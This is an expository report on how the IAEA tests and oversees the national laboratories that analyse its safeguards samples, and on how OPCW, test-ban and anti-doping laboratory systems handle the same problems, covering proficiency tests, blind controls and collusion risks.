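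The organisers decided that the uranium was fit for use anyway, because the plutonium was uniform and several experienced participants had reproduced the reference values for uranium. The second argument is partly circular, because the organisers used participants' results to support the values by which they judged them. The plutonium check also could not reveal stray natural uranium in an ampoule.

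In this case the risk was probably small. Each ampoule held about 100 nanograms of uranium. To shift the uranium-235/238 ratio by 0.5 percent, roughly 8 nanograms of natural uranium would have had to get in, about three times what a typical swipe carries.

The uranium-236 reference value was a more serious problem. It was 2.9 atoms per million atoms of uranium-238, with an expanded uncertainty of 1.5, about 52 percent of the value. The IAEA's goal was 10 percent. Jakopič and colleagues acknowledge that the value was too uncertain for the test's purpose.

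Two network laboratories reported 4.30 and 2.67 atoms per million, each with a stated margin of less than 3 percent, so at least one was wrong. Both still had satisfactory zeta-scores and acceptable uncertainties, because the reference value was uncertain enough to be compatible with either result. For the same reason, the organisers could not tell which laboratory was wrong. The z-scores, 9.7 and −1.6, can't be used to decide, because the formula for z ignores the uncertainty of the reference value.

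### Tests with particles

A laboratory that can measure a dissolved sample may still have trouble with single particles. The first NUSIMEP test on particles took place in 2008. To make the samples, staff let uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, react with moist air, and solid uranium particles settled on graphite discs. According to *NUSIMEP-6* (2009), 15 institutes reported results, including seven network laboratories. They could measure uranium-235/238 but had more difficulty with uranium-234 and uranium-236.

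NUSIMEP-7, in 2011, was harder. Participants received two discs, one with particles of a single composition and the other with a mixture of two. They had to work out which disc was which and measure ten particles of each composition. The allowed standard deviation for the uranium-235/238 ratio was 0.5 percent, half the 2008 limit.

Seventeen of the 24 registered participants reported results. On the disc with one composition, 47 percent of the z-scores for uranium-235/238 were satisfactory. On the mixed disc, 41 percent were satisfactory for one composition and 35 percent for the other. Truyens and colleagues conclude that the participants "in general performed quite well", considering the strict goals. All three laboratories that used a new, larger type of ion-beam instrument did very well, which suggests better equipment could solve part of the problem.

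The organisers again had trouble with their own material. The uranium-235/238 ratio should have varied by no more than 0.15 percent between discs, but they measured a variation of 0.64 percent. If the discs had really differed that much, a laboratory that measured its disc perfectly would have had roughly a 12 percent chance of a z-score above 2. Truyens and colleagues attribute the higher figure to their checking method, which was too imprecise to confirm such a small variation. They kept the material because every batch was on average within 1 percent of the certified value.

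For NUSIMEP-9, participants again had to measure ten particles, this time all of one composition, and could also report how much uranium each particle contained. *Certification of a Uranium Micro-particle Reference Material* (Richter, Venchiarutti and colleagues, 2019) reports that thirty laboratories registered. Shipping began in October 2018, and results were due in March 2019, according to the Joint Research Centre's *NUSIMEP-9* (2018). One laboratory's figure for the uranium per particle was within 0.6 percent of the certified value.

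These tests leave out some of the hardest parts of real work. Laboratories did not have to lift particles from a dirty cloth or find five unusual grains among thousands of ordinary ones. In NUSIMEP-8 they received a solution, so they did not have to burn and dissolve a swipe. A good score shows that a laboratory can measure the material it is given, but not that it would have found an important grain. In their feedback on NUSIMEP-8, participants asked for certified test swipes.

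### Making a reference particle

The particles in NUSIMEP-9 later went on sale as the reference material IRMM-2329P. Venchiarutti and colleagues describe how three institutions produced and checked them.

A research centre at Jülich, in Germany, made uranium oxide particles from certified uranium solutions mixed to the desired composition. A vibrating nozzle broke the liquid into tiny droplets of equal size. At 500 °C the water and alcohol evaporated, and each droplet left a solid ball about 1.4 micrometres across. Staff collected the particles, washed them into alcohol and spread them over 110 carbon discs, about 15,000 on each.

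The Joint Research Centre's laboratory at Geel, in Belgium, then measured how much uranium a particle contained. Staff used fine glass needles under a microscope to place ten particles at a time on a metal filament, then added a known amount of uranium-233 as a tracer. They discarded measurements in which the tracer and the dissolved particles had not mixed properly. The remaining 31 measurements averaged 3.58 picograms (trillionths of a gram) per particle.

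The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf checked this figure with a different type of mass spectrometer and different tracers. The two laboratories did not tell each other their results. Seibersdorf obtained 3.56 picograms, which is statistically indistinguishable from the Geel value.

Agreement between separate teams with different instruments is good evidence, but the teams were not fully independent because Geel had picked out the particles for both. One sample that should have contained five particles held only about 2.9 picograms of uranium, roughly the amount in one. Seibersdorf concluded that four particles had probably been lost during the transfer and left the sample out of the average. That loss was large enough to be obvious, but if Geel had made a subtler mistake in handling every sample, the same error could have appeared in both laboratories' results.

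*Preparation and Certification of the Uranium Oxide Micro Particles IRMM-2329P* (Truyens, Dürr and colleagues, 2020) reports certified values for the particles' isotope ratios and the mass of uranium per particle. The expanded uncertainty is about 0.04 percent for the uranium-235/238 ratio. For the mass it is about 18 percent, mostly because the amount of uranium varies from particle to particle.

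Materials like this are scarce. In 2011, Truyens and colleagues described the lack of particle reference materials as a significant drawback for laboratories. In 2022 the IAEA still listed their limited availability as a problem, because a uniform material is slow and expensive to make. It was looking for particles of plutonium and of uranium mixed with plutonium or thorium, as well as materials to test age measurements. Savannah River qualified to make reference particles in 2023, after more than six years of development. Another US laboratory, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, qualified the same year after work that began in 2017, according to *PNNL Qualified to Produce Microparticles for IAEA* (Brim, 2023).

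The scarcity of certified particles also makes it harder to keep a test secret. Laboratories calibrate their instruments with these particles and know their published composition. If the IAEA put the same particles on a blind control swipe, an experienced analyst might recognise them, especially since identical spheres don't look like ordinary dust from a nuclear plant. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory can make particles to the IAEA's choice of size and composition, which would avoid part of this problem.

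### After qualification

After a laboratory qualifies, the IAEA keeps testing it with blind control samples, interlaboratory comparisons and technical meetings. Blind control samples are the best test of everyday work, because a laboratory has no reason to give them special care. The IAEA's own laboratory and the US Department of Energy make control swipes for bulk analysis, and the IAEA writes that it is hard to make them resemble inspection samples.

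In a comparison, participants know they are being tested and may assign their best analyst. But because many laboratories measure the same material, the organisers can see whether a problem affects one laboratory or everyone who uses a certain method. For 2022 and 2023, the IAEA planned one comparison on bulk analysis of environmental samples, one on particles and two on nuclear material.

At technical meetings, experts discuss the results, share improvements in method, and revise the objectives for monitoring performance. *Annual Technical Meeting*, a notice from ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, describes a four-day meeting in Vienna in October 2025 about the 2024 Nuclear Material Round Robin. Such meetings let weak laboratories learn from strong ones and give members some influence over the standards they have to meet.

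It is less clear what happens to a member that performs badly. Members do seem to need to maintain their qualification, since Savannah River took part in the 2019 round robin partly for that purpose. But the IAEA's 2022 plan for coordinating the network doesn't specify a score at which a member would be suspended or a number of failures after which it would have to qualify again. The NUSIMEP tests cannot fill this gap, because the organisers promise not to reveal which laboratory produced which result.

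The IAEA can act on the results of its own blind samples and comparisons, where it knows which laboratories took part. It could presumably ask a weak laboratory to correct its method, or send it fewer samples. But capacity is already short and a replacement would probably need years to qualify, so the IAEA has a strong reason to help a weak laboratory improve rather than drop it.

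## Would the design catch a laboratory that served its own government?

Training can help a laboratory make fewer mistakes, but it won't stop one from measuring a swipe correctly and then reporting a false result to please its government. No well-known case exists of a network laboratory doing this, though a successful deception would leave little trace. Governments own or fund most of the laboratories, some of which also work on nuclear weapons.

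### Who runs the laboratories

In mid-2025 the network had 26 laboratories, with at least one in each of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The others were in Australia, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Japan and South Korea. Some members never handle dust. Hungary's laboratory tests heavy water, and the research centre at Jülich makes reference particles. The IAEA's programme for 2022–2023 lists the laboratories that had qualified to analyse swipes.

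| Country or body | Particle analysis | Bulk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Seibersdorf | Seibersdorf |
| European Commission | Joint Research Centre, Karlsruhe | – |
| Australia | University of Western Australia | Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation |
| Brazil | – | Institute of Radiation Protection and Dosimetry |
| Britain | Atomic Weapons Establishment | – |
| China | China Institute of Atomic Energy | – |
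| France | Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) | Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) |
| Japan | Atomic Energy Agency | Atomic Energy Agency |
| Russia | Laboratory for Microparticle Analysis | Khlopin Radium Institute |
| South Korea | Atomic Energy Research Institute | Atomic Energy Research Institute |
| United States | Air Force Technical Applications Center | Los Alamos, Livermore, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest |

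Los Alamos and Livermore design American nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment builds Britain's. The French commission develops France's weapons and also does civil research. The US Air Force center monitors foreign nuclear tests. The United States has the most laboratories in the network, with six from the Department of Energy and one from the armed forces, according to the Savannah River National Laboratory's web page *Network of Analytical Laboratories*.

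A government's motive for cheating depends on its position. The United States and Russia are known to have made weapons material, so their laboratories have little to hide about samples from their own countries, but they might be tempted to protect an ally or incriminate a rival. A laboratory in a country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan or Brazil, could have more to hide if it received a swipe from a domestic plant. The IAEA can prevent that, because it knows where each swipe came from and chooses which laboratory gets it. Its 2022 plan for coordinating the network contains no rule against sending a state's swipes to that state's own laboratory, though the staff who assign samples could easily follow one.

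### What the IAEA cannot do for itself

The IAEA hardly needs outside laboratories for declared nuclear material. In 2022 its own laboratory at Seibersdorf did all the routine analyses that check operators' accounting records, with the network as a backup. But the IAEA depends on the network for dust samples, because Seibersdorf can handle at most a fifth of them.

That dependence slows analysis. A sample now takes an extra month, and Balsley and colleagues attribute most of that delay to the existing members' limited capacity. During that month a plant can clean up before inspectors return for more swipes. New members may not help. Canada and the Czech Republic joined the list of countries between 2022 and 2025, but Canada's candidate in 2022 was trying to qualify to analyze nuclear material, where the IAEA wanted no more capacity.

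The shortage may also be reducing the number of independent checks on each sample. The IAEA counted a rise of nearly 50 percent in analyses of environmental samples over the ten years to 2022, while Balsley and colleagues report that the number of samples doubled over roughly the ten years to 2024. The periods differ and the IAEA may have counted loosely, but if both figures are right, the average sample now gets fewer analyses.

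The growth may have paused since then. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) cites an IAEA video that gives nearly 1,000 samples for 2025, compared with 1,165 of all kinds in 2023. The video apparently did not separate swipes from samples of nuclear material, so the number of swipes could still have risen.

For some measurements the IAEA has depended entirely on its network laboratories. Analysts can find plutonium particles by bombarding the dust with neutrons in a reactor. Plutonium and uranium-235 atoms split, and the fragments leave tracks in a plastic film that show which particles to measure. In 2022 only network laboratories offered this analysis, while Seibersdorf was still developing a laser method for the same kind of particle. In January 2026 the IAEA still listed the analysis of mixed uranium and plutonium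 particles among the capabilities for which it needs outside support. Seibersdorf could look for plutonium by bulk analysis, but it might not have been able to repeat a network laboratory's finding about a single particle.

Even Seibersdorf relies partly on voluntary help from member states. In 2022 the instruments in its environmental laboratory would have cost about €10 million to replace, and the laboratory was looking for outside money to replace one mass spectrometer, at €850,000. It also asked governments for "cost-free experts", specialists a member state provides at its own expense.

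### What blind controls would catch

A careless laboratory is the easiest to catch. If it lets stray uranium into its samples, it will report uranium on blanks. If its instrument reads uranium-235 too high, the error will appear in the controls as well as in the real swipes. It isn't trying to hide anything, so its mistakes on controls are a fair guide to its other work.

Now suppose that a laboratory deliberately alters a share f of its results, chosen at random, and can't tell controls from real samples. Each control has a probability of 1 − f of escaping alteration. If the IAEA sends k controls, all of them escape with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance that the laboratory alters at least one is

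P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The chance falls quickly if the laboratory cheats less often.

| Share of results altered | Chance of altering at least one of 10 controls | Controls needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

The IAEA's plan does not specify how many controls each laboratory would get, but a rough estimate shows how much work they would add. If 600 samples a year go to two laboratories each, and Seibersdorf does 120 of the resulting 1,200 analyses, the 16 outside laboratories on the 2022 lists average about 68 each. Sending each of them ten controls a year would add 160 analyses, or 15 percent more work for a network that is already behind. At that rate, the IAEA would need about 30 years to have a 95 percent chance of catching a laboratory that alters 1 percent of its results.

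The formula also assumes that every control could reveal the alteration. A laboratory that wants to protect a secret enrichment plant would report enriched uranium as natural uranium and report everything else correctly, including blanks and actual natural uranium. If only three of the ten controls contain enriched uranium, then k is 3, and a laboratory that hides a fifth of its enriched results has only a 49 percent chance of altering a control.

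The laboratory is even less likely to be caught if it can recognise controls, which the IAEA admits are hard to make realistic. If it spots half of them and reports those honestly, the probability that it alters at least one of ten controls falls from 89 to 65 percent. Some members have an advantage because the US Department of Energy makes some of the control swipes for bulk analysis, and four of its own laboratories do bulk analysis for the IAEA. A control is useless if the laboratory can find out what is on it, so the IAEA would do better to test the American laboratories with swipes made at Seibersdorf.

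A failed control doesn't prove that a laboratory cheated. If honest laboratories get 5 percent of controls wrong, each has a 40 percent chance of failing at least one of ten controls. If the IAEA becomes suspicious only after two failures, it will wrongly suspect an honest laboratory about 9 percent of the time. It will catch a laboratory that makes honest errors at the same rate and also alters a fifth of its results about 73 percent of the time.

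### A single altered result

A cleverer laboratory would report every control correctly and falsify only the sample that mattered to its government. It would have to recognise that sample despite the code, which is possible when the uranium is unusual. If it then reported finding nothing, no number of blind controls would expose it. The only laboratory evidence against it would be another laboratory's measurement of the same material or of a matching swipe.

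Even a contradictory result from another laboratory may not show that a laboratory is hiding findings, because honest laboratories also disagree. In the earlier example with five enriched grains spread over six cloths, suppose one laboratory finds enriched uranium and a second reports none. If the first laboratory's cloth carried at least one grain, the second's had a 45 percent chance of carrying none. An evaluator who had put the chance that the second laboratory was hiding such results at 1 percent should raise it to only about 2 percent.

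The evidence accumulates if the laboratory does it repeatedly. After five such disagreements in a row in which the same laboratory finds nothing, the evaluator's estimate should be about 35 percent, and after ten, about 97 percent. These figures assume that the evaluator knows roughly how many grains there were. The IAEA can look for such patterns because its database lets analysts search results by laboratory, but a government that asks for a false result only once in ten years would leave no pattern.

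For a laboratory, falsely reporting enriched uranium is riskier than hiding it. The IAEA would investigate the finding and could ask the laboratory to hand over the grain it claims to have found, although a small grain may not survive the analysis. A report that nothing was found usually prompts no investigation, and it gives the IAEA no grain to ask for.

Some governments might trust only the results from Seibersdorf. If Seibersdorf received a cloth from a fifth of the kits, chosen at random, it would have a 20 percent chance of checking any single altered result. If a laboratory altered ten results, Seibersdorf would have an 89 percent chance of checking at least one of them. Instead of choosing at random, the IAEA could reserve Seibersdorf's time for the plants where a false result would do the most harm, but it would then check routine samples less often.

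### Collusion

Two laboratories can defeat a split sample if both lie. The ten laboratories on the 2022 particle list make 45 possible pairs. If two of them colluded and the IAEA chose pairs at random, those two would receive the same kit one time in 45. If three colluded, two of them would receive the same kit one time in 15.

No country had more than one laboratory on the particle list, so a pair drawn from it could not come from a single country. The bulk list had four American laboratories out of eleven, so a random pair would be all-American 11 percent of the time. Allied governments might also want the same answer. Seven of the ten particle laboratories were in the United States or countries allied with it, counting the European Commission's laboratory in Germany, and nearly half of all possible pairs would come entirely from that group. A state on bad terms with Washington would have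 little reason to be reassured when two such laboratories agreed, although an alliance is not evidence of collusion.

The IAEA could instead pair laboratories whose governments distrust each other. If an American and a Chinese laboratory both found enriched uranium in a third country, the result would be hard to explain as a political favour. But only two of the ten particle laboratories were Russian or Chinese. If all 600 yearly samples had to go to one of these two, each laboratory would receive 300, more than four times the average load. Such pairing is therefore practical only for the most important samples.

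To collude over a particular kit, laboratories would also need to know that they had matching cloths. The IAEA could make this harder by giving the cloths unrelated numbers. But its software for the network records which laboratory has which sample, so a government that broke into it might find the matches without comparing numbers. In 2022 the IAEA described that software as outdated and hard to maintain, and wanted money to rebuild it. Staff from different laboratories also have opportunities to talk about samples, because they know each other from the IAEA's technical meetings. One of the stated aims of the IAEA's coordination staff is a "collegial working relationship" among all members.

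Two laboratories can report the same false result without communicating. If both recognise a sample and both governments want to protect the plant it came from, each can report that it found nothing. The IAEA would see two matching results and probably close the case. In the five-grain example, two honest laboratories would both find nothing 13 percent of the time, so the agreement would not look suspicious.

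### Can rival laboratories agree?

Los Alamos, Livermore and the China Institute of Atomic Energy have tested whether they could agree on the age of uranium. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230. When chemists purify uranium they remove the thorium, which then begins to build up again. For uranium that is a few decades old, the age follows from a simple approximation:

age in years ≈ 354,000 × (number of thorium-230 atoms / number of uranium-234 atoms)

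A ratio of 0.000158, for example, corresponds to about 56 years. At that age, a 1 percent error in the ratio moves the date by about seven months.

Each of the three laboratories obtained its own samples of two certified American uranium powders and used its own chemistry. The manufacturer had purified the first powder in June 1958 and the second on 31 December 1957. The laboratories' dates ranged from March 1956 to January 1959 for the first powder and from December 1955 to October 1957 for the second. These results agree with the true dates within the stated uncertainties, but they averaged seven months too early for the first powder and eleven months too early for the second, perhaps because the original purification had left some thorium behind.

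For the second powder, the Chinese results gave somewhat earlier dates than the American ones. The participants thought environmental thorium had probably contaminated the Chinese laboratory's material. One of the laboratory's tracers also contained some thorium-230, the isotope the tracer was supposed to help measure. The three teams looked for technical causes of the differences.

This is good evidence that rival laboratories can do compatible work, but weak evidence that they would be honest under pressure. The purification dates were on record, so the test was not blind, and no government stood to gain from a wrong date. The laboratories were also not completely independent, because all three used American reference uranium to calibrate their uranium tracers, and Livermore sent the other two the thorium standard for comparing their thorium measurements. A mistake in one of these standards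 could have produced a common-cause error, which is one that several laboratories share because they rely on the same method, material or assumption.

A larger group has compared how well different methods can distinguish two similar objects. In 2017 the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, whose specialists trace nuclear material found outside official control, sent participating laboratories matching sets of two uranium fuel pellets. The manufacturers had used the same starting materials but different processes. The pellets' average isotopic compositions were similar, but the isotopes were distributed differently inside them. *Uncovering uranium isotopic heterogeneity of fuel pellets*, a joint paper on the exercise, compares the techniques participants used to map these differences. Its contributors came from Livermore, Pacific Northwest, the Atomic Weapons Establishment,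 the French commission and the Laboratory for Microparticle Analysis in Moscow, among others.

The pellets show why evaluators need to know what each laboratory measured. A laboratory that dissolved both pellets could correctly report that they were much alike, while one that measured small spots could correctly report that they were different. If an American laboratory used the first method and a Russian laboratory the second, an outsider might wrongly attribute the disagreement to politics.

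Six laboratories ran into a different problem when they measured 69 impurities in two uranium materials. Impurities can help show where uranium came from and how a plant processed it. Most of the measurements used a mass spectrometer that heats the sample in a plasma, where atoms can join and be mistaken for a heavier element. An argon atom joined to an oxygen atom, for example, has almost the same mass as an iron atom. The laboratories found interferences of this general kind that they had not allowed for. They also had trouble dissolving samples, correcting for contamination and estimating their uncertainties.

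The organisers had no known values to score the laboratories against, so they calculated consensus values from the participants' results. Consensus values are useful when nothing better exists, but they can't expose an error that most laboratories share. Suppose the true amount of an impurity is 100 units, five laboratories overlook the same interference and report 115, and the sixth avoids it and reports 100. The average is 112.5, so the only correct laboratory appears to be the least accurate, even though all six reported their results honestly.

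### Should the IAEA rely on national laboratories at all?

A state under inspection could object that its rivals' employees are analysing its dust. The IAEA answers that a section of its own staff distributes the samples anonymously and runs the quality controls, and that its own evaluators draw the conclusions. This is a fairly strong defence against a false accusation, because an invented grain of enriched uranium has to fit everything else the IAEA knows. It is weaker against a false all-clear, because the grain a laboratory leaves out of its report may be the only sign of a well-hidden plant.

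The IAEA could instead analyse every swipe itself. If costs rose in proportion to the number of samples, Seibersdorf would need about €40 million more in instruments to go from analysing a fifth of the samples to all of them, plus money for buildings and staff. Governments could afford that, but the Department of Safeguards already had €69.1 million of unfunded work in its 2022–2023 budget, up from €45.7 million four years earlier. The IAEA says it wants an "optimal balance" between its own laboratories and outside ones. It also wants the network to have enough capacity to keep working if one or more laboratories temporarily drop out.

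National laboratories provide a check on the IAEA as well as on each other, which is a better reason to keep them than cost. If Seibersdorf did all the analysis, states would have to trust one laboratory in the same department that evaluates them, and a mistake in its methods could affect every result. For this purpose, it matters more that the laboratories answer to different governments than that each one is neutral, so the large American share of the bulk list is a weakness even if all four laboratories are honest.

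States could also object that the membership is unrepresentative. In 2025 the IAEA listed no network laboratory in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia. It invites new members, but it looks for candidates that already have suitable buildings, equipment and experience, which favours countries with large nuclear programmes. It seeks these candidates through the support programmes that member states run to assist safeguards. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates both had support programmes by January 2026, so a laboratory in either country could eventually join.

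## What do chemical weapons, test-ban and anti-doping laboratories do differently?

Three other international bodies rely on laboratories whose home countries may have a stake in the result. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the ban on chemical weapons, the preparatory body for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty watches for nuclear explosions, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees drug testing in sport. Some of their rules are stricter than the IAEA's, and some give the accused more protection.

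### How the OPCW chooses its laboratories

The OPCW designates laboratories to analyse samples from real investigations. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) listed 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026. The United States, Russia, China, India and South Korea have two each, and Iran and Pakistan have one each. One of the American laboratories, Livermore, also analyses swipes for the IAEA.

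A laboratory seeking OPCW designation needs accreditation to an international quality standard and good grades in three consecutive OPCW proficiency tests. The OPCW runs two tests a year, and a designated laboratory must normally take at least one. For each test, one laboratory adds several chemicals to the samples, and the participants have to identify them. A participant gets an A for identifying all of them, a B for all but one, a C if it identifies more than it misses, and a D if it identifies fewer than half.

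Three As, or two As and a B, meet the standard. A single C therefore keeps a laboratory below it until the laboratory has taken three more tests, about a year and a half later. The OPCW can suspend a laboratory that falls below the standard or withdraw its designation, and in both cases stops sending it real samples. Four laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. They were presumably the four with published grades below the standard, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

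The OPCW publishes each laboratory's name beside its grade, whereas the organisers of the NUSIMEP tests identify participants only by code. In the 58th OPCW test, which ended in March 2026, 12 of the 25 regular participants got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D (OPCW, 2026). A Hungarian army laboratory named all seven chemicals and still got a D, because its data did not adequately support any of the identifications. A laboratory that makes errors must explain their cause and remedy in writing before it may take another test.

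The laboratories run part of the programme themselves. For the 58th test, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the answers. The OPCW gave each an A for this work and counted it towards the laboratory's record. Each laboratory's last three grades were A, B and A, so one of its two As came from helping with a test rather than analysing an unknown sample.

### The penalty for a false positive

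A laboratory fails an OPCW proficiency test if it reports even one chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there, but it loses only one point for missing a chemical. Member states adopted these rules in the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), and the OPCW still gives an F for a false positive. If a laboratory wrongly finds nerve agent, one state may accuse another of using or making it. The OPCW's fact sheet *Sampling and Analysis* lists false positives among the biggest challenges because they undermine the credibility of results.

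The rule encourages laboratories to leave out any chemical they are unsure of. Suppose a laboratory is certain of six of the seven chemicals and 90 percent sure of the seventh. If it leaves the seventh out, it gets a B and may well keep its designation. If it reports the seventh, it has a 90 percent chance of an A and a 10 percent chance of an F.

Recent results fit this incentive. In the 56th and 58th tests, the regular participants that submitted reports had 359 opportunities to identify a chemical. They missed or failed to document it 81 times, or 23 percent, and none got an F for a false positive. The figures don't show whether this was due to caution or lack of skill. Laboratories do sometimes make the more serious mistake of reporting a false positive, and the OPCW (2022) counted seven in the 51st test.

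The 56th test also shows how two laboratories can share an error. According to the grades that the OPCW (2025) published, 16 of the 23 laboratories that submitted reports missed the same chemical, N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide. Fourteen of the 23 appear on the 2026 list of designated laboratories. Across all eight chemicals in the test, those 14 had an average miss rate of 12.5 percent. If their errors were independent, two of them would both miss a given chemical about 1.6 percent of the time. But seven of the 14 missed this one, so the chance that a randomly chosen pair would both miss it was

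7/14 × 6/13 ≈ 0.23

That is about 15 times the rate that independent errors would produce. If a substance is hard for all laboratories to detect, two of them agreeing that a sample is clean is therefore much weaker evidence.

### Split samples from Ukraine

When the OPCW sends samples from an inspection to outside laboratories, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it to use at least two. The OPCW's Director-General chooses them, and it does not publicly disclose which laboratories worked on a case, according to its fact sheet *Designated Laboratories*. The fact sheet describes inspectors splitting a sample into eight portions: one for the inspected state, two for analysis on site and five in reserve for outside laboratories.

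According to a Livermore report, *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, an outside laboratory in a real case receives three unmarked containers, which hold the real sample, a control and a blank. But in the proficiency tests of the time, the laboratory received pairs of containers and knew which one was the blank.

The OPCW used split samples after Ukraine reported that drones had dropped gas grenades on border guards' positions in October 2024. Ukrainian investigators collected four grenades, three soil samples and two vegetation samples. They took one soil sample and one vegetation sample several metres from the grenades, as controls. OPCW staff checked the seals and took the samples to their own laboratory, where Ukrainian observers watched staff prepare them. The OPCW then sent one set of portions to each of two designated laboratories. The OPCW (2025) reported that both found CS, a tear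 gas, in all four grenades and that neither found any relevant chemical in the controls.

The two laboratories disagreed about one soil sample, taken from under two grenades that were taped together. One found nothing relevant, while the other found CS and two explosives. The OPCW (2025) printed both results in a corrected table, but it reported no third analysis and did not explain the difference. It still concluded that soil from where the grenades had lain contained CS or its breakdown products, so in effect it gave more weight to the positive result.

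That was reasonable here because CS may be unevenly spread in soil, OPCW laboratories have good reason to report only what they can document, and the grenades themselves contained CS. Without the grenades, the same approach would have let one mistaken or dishonest laboratory decide the case.

Controls from the scene can also be ambiguous. In a later case near the village of Mariivka, soil taken as a control about 15 metres from a grenade contained a very low level of CS, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025). The CS might have drifted there or remained from an earlier incident, a doubt that would not arise with a blank prepared in a clean laboratory.

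### A control mistaken for evidence

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison, and the OPCW sent samples to four laboratories. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said that Moscow had obtained confidential findings from one of them, the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland. According to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*, he said the findings showed a different agent, BZ, and its precursor.

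The OPCW replied that the precursor came from its own control sample and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Two laboratories had reported it, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). They passed the test by detecting it. But because the containers are unmarked, anyone who sees a leaked result without the key can mistake a control for the real sample.

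The OPCW could not easily settle the matter by releasing the laboratories' full reports, because it withholds them from states to protect their identities. Its head of laboratory briefed the member states, but they still had to trust the OPCW about what it had put in the control. In future, the OPCW could deposit a sealed description of each control with several states before the results arrive, and open the description if a dispute follows.

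Russia, the accused state, also had little chance to check the result. Under the convention, an inspected state may keep part of every sample and add comments to the final report. But in the Salisbury and Ukraine cases, the accusing state had asked the OPCW for help, so it received the report and decided whether to share it. The rules for such requests gave Russia no part of the samples to test.

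### Test-ban laboratories

The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, but most of its monitoring network already operates. At stations that monitor radioactive dust, a pump usually draws air through a filter for a day, and a detector then measures the filter's radiation. Governments negotiated the treaty's list of 16 laboratories that can measure the filters again, while the test-ban organisation's technical staff certify the laboratories and assign the work. Two of the institutions that run these laboratories, Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, also analyse swipes for the IAEA.

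The test-ban laboratories re-measure some ordinary filters to check the monitoring stations' detectors. If a filter carries several man-made isotopes at unusual levels, including one produced by fission, staff divide it and send the parts to two laboratories. In yearly proficiency tests, the laboratories have to identify the isotopes in a sample and measure the radioactivity of each. They might therefore name the wrong substance, as an OPCW laboratory might, or get a measurement wrong, as an IAEA laboratory might.

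A second analysis has to happen quickly. Barium-140, one of the isotopes a nuclear explosion produces, has a half-life of about 13 days. If a filter reaches a laboratory after 26 days, only a quarter of its barium-140 is left. The laboratory can correct for the decay, but it records only a quarter as many counts in the same measuring time, which doubles the random error as a share of the result.

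Labelling the filters with codes would hide little, because the stations' locations are public. A station's name doesn't identify a suspect anyway, since wind can carry debris across borders. The organisation gives its data to all participating states and leaves them to judge what happened. The treaty doesn't name anyone to settle disagreements between laboratories. Once the treaty is in force, a suspected state will have to answer requests for clarification, and 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council will be able to approve an on-site inspection. The inspected state may keep portions of the samples that inspectors collect.

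### The A and B samples in sport

In sport, the body that orders a drug test chooses a WADA-accredited laboratory. The athlete divides a urine sample between two numbered bottles, A and B, and seals them. The laboratory learns the number, the sport and the athlete's sex, but not their name.

The laboratory opens the A bottle first. If it finds a banned substance, the athlete can request analysis of the B bottle and attend the opening or send a representative. The finding is dropped if the B sample does not confirm it. If the athlete waives the B analysis, the A result can be enough to establish a violation.

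The same laboratory normally analyses both bottles, so the second analysis will probably repeat any error in the method, though it can expose a mislabelled tube or stray contamination. To challenge the method, the athlete can request the laboratory's records and, in international cases, appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The World Anti-Doping Code presumes that the laboratory followed the rules. If the athlete shows a departure from the rules that could reasonably have caused the finding, the anti-doping authority has to prove that the departure did not cause it.

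WADA gives laboratories both blind and double-blind tests. In a blind test, the laboratory knows it is being tested but not what the sample contains. In a double-blind test, the sample looks like an athlete's, so the laboratory doesn't know it is being tested. The IAEA's blind control samples are likewise meant to look like real swipes. WADA penalises a false positive more heavily than a missed substance, and it can suspend a laboratory or revoke its accreditation.

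These safeguards did not stop the Moscow laboratory from serving its government. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, found in 2016 that the laboratory had reported hundreds of positive samples as negative. When a first analysis was positive, the laboratory told officials. The samples carried numbers instead of names, but the officials were able to use the number to identify the athlete, and the sports ministry decided whom to protect. Much of the evidence came from the laboratory's former director rather than from WADA's tests.

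The right to a second analysis could not have exposed this, because nobody opens a B bottle after a negative A result. Storing samples offers some protection against false negatives. Sports authorities can store and reanalyse samples for up to ten years, and reanalysis of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics caught more than a hundred athletes who had passed the first time. An outside laboratory can reanalyse a stored sample without relying on the first laboratory's report, provided nobody has tampered with the sample.

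### Yes-or-no findings and measured quantities

A laboratory that reports a banned chemical has to show that the chemical is present, but the amount often matters little. The OPCW's 1997 criteria therefore call for consistent results from at least two different analytical techniques, along with all the supporting data. They do not require the laboratory to measure the amount.

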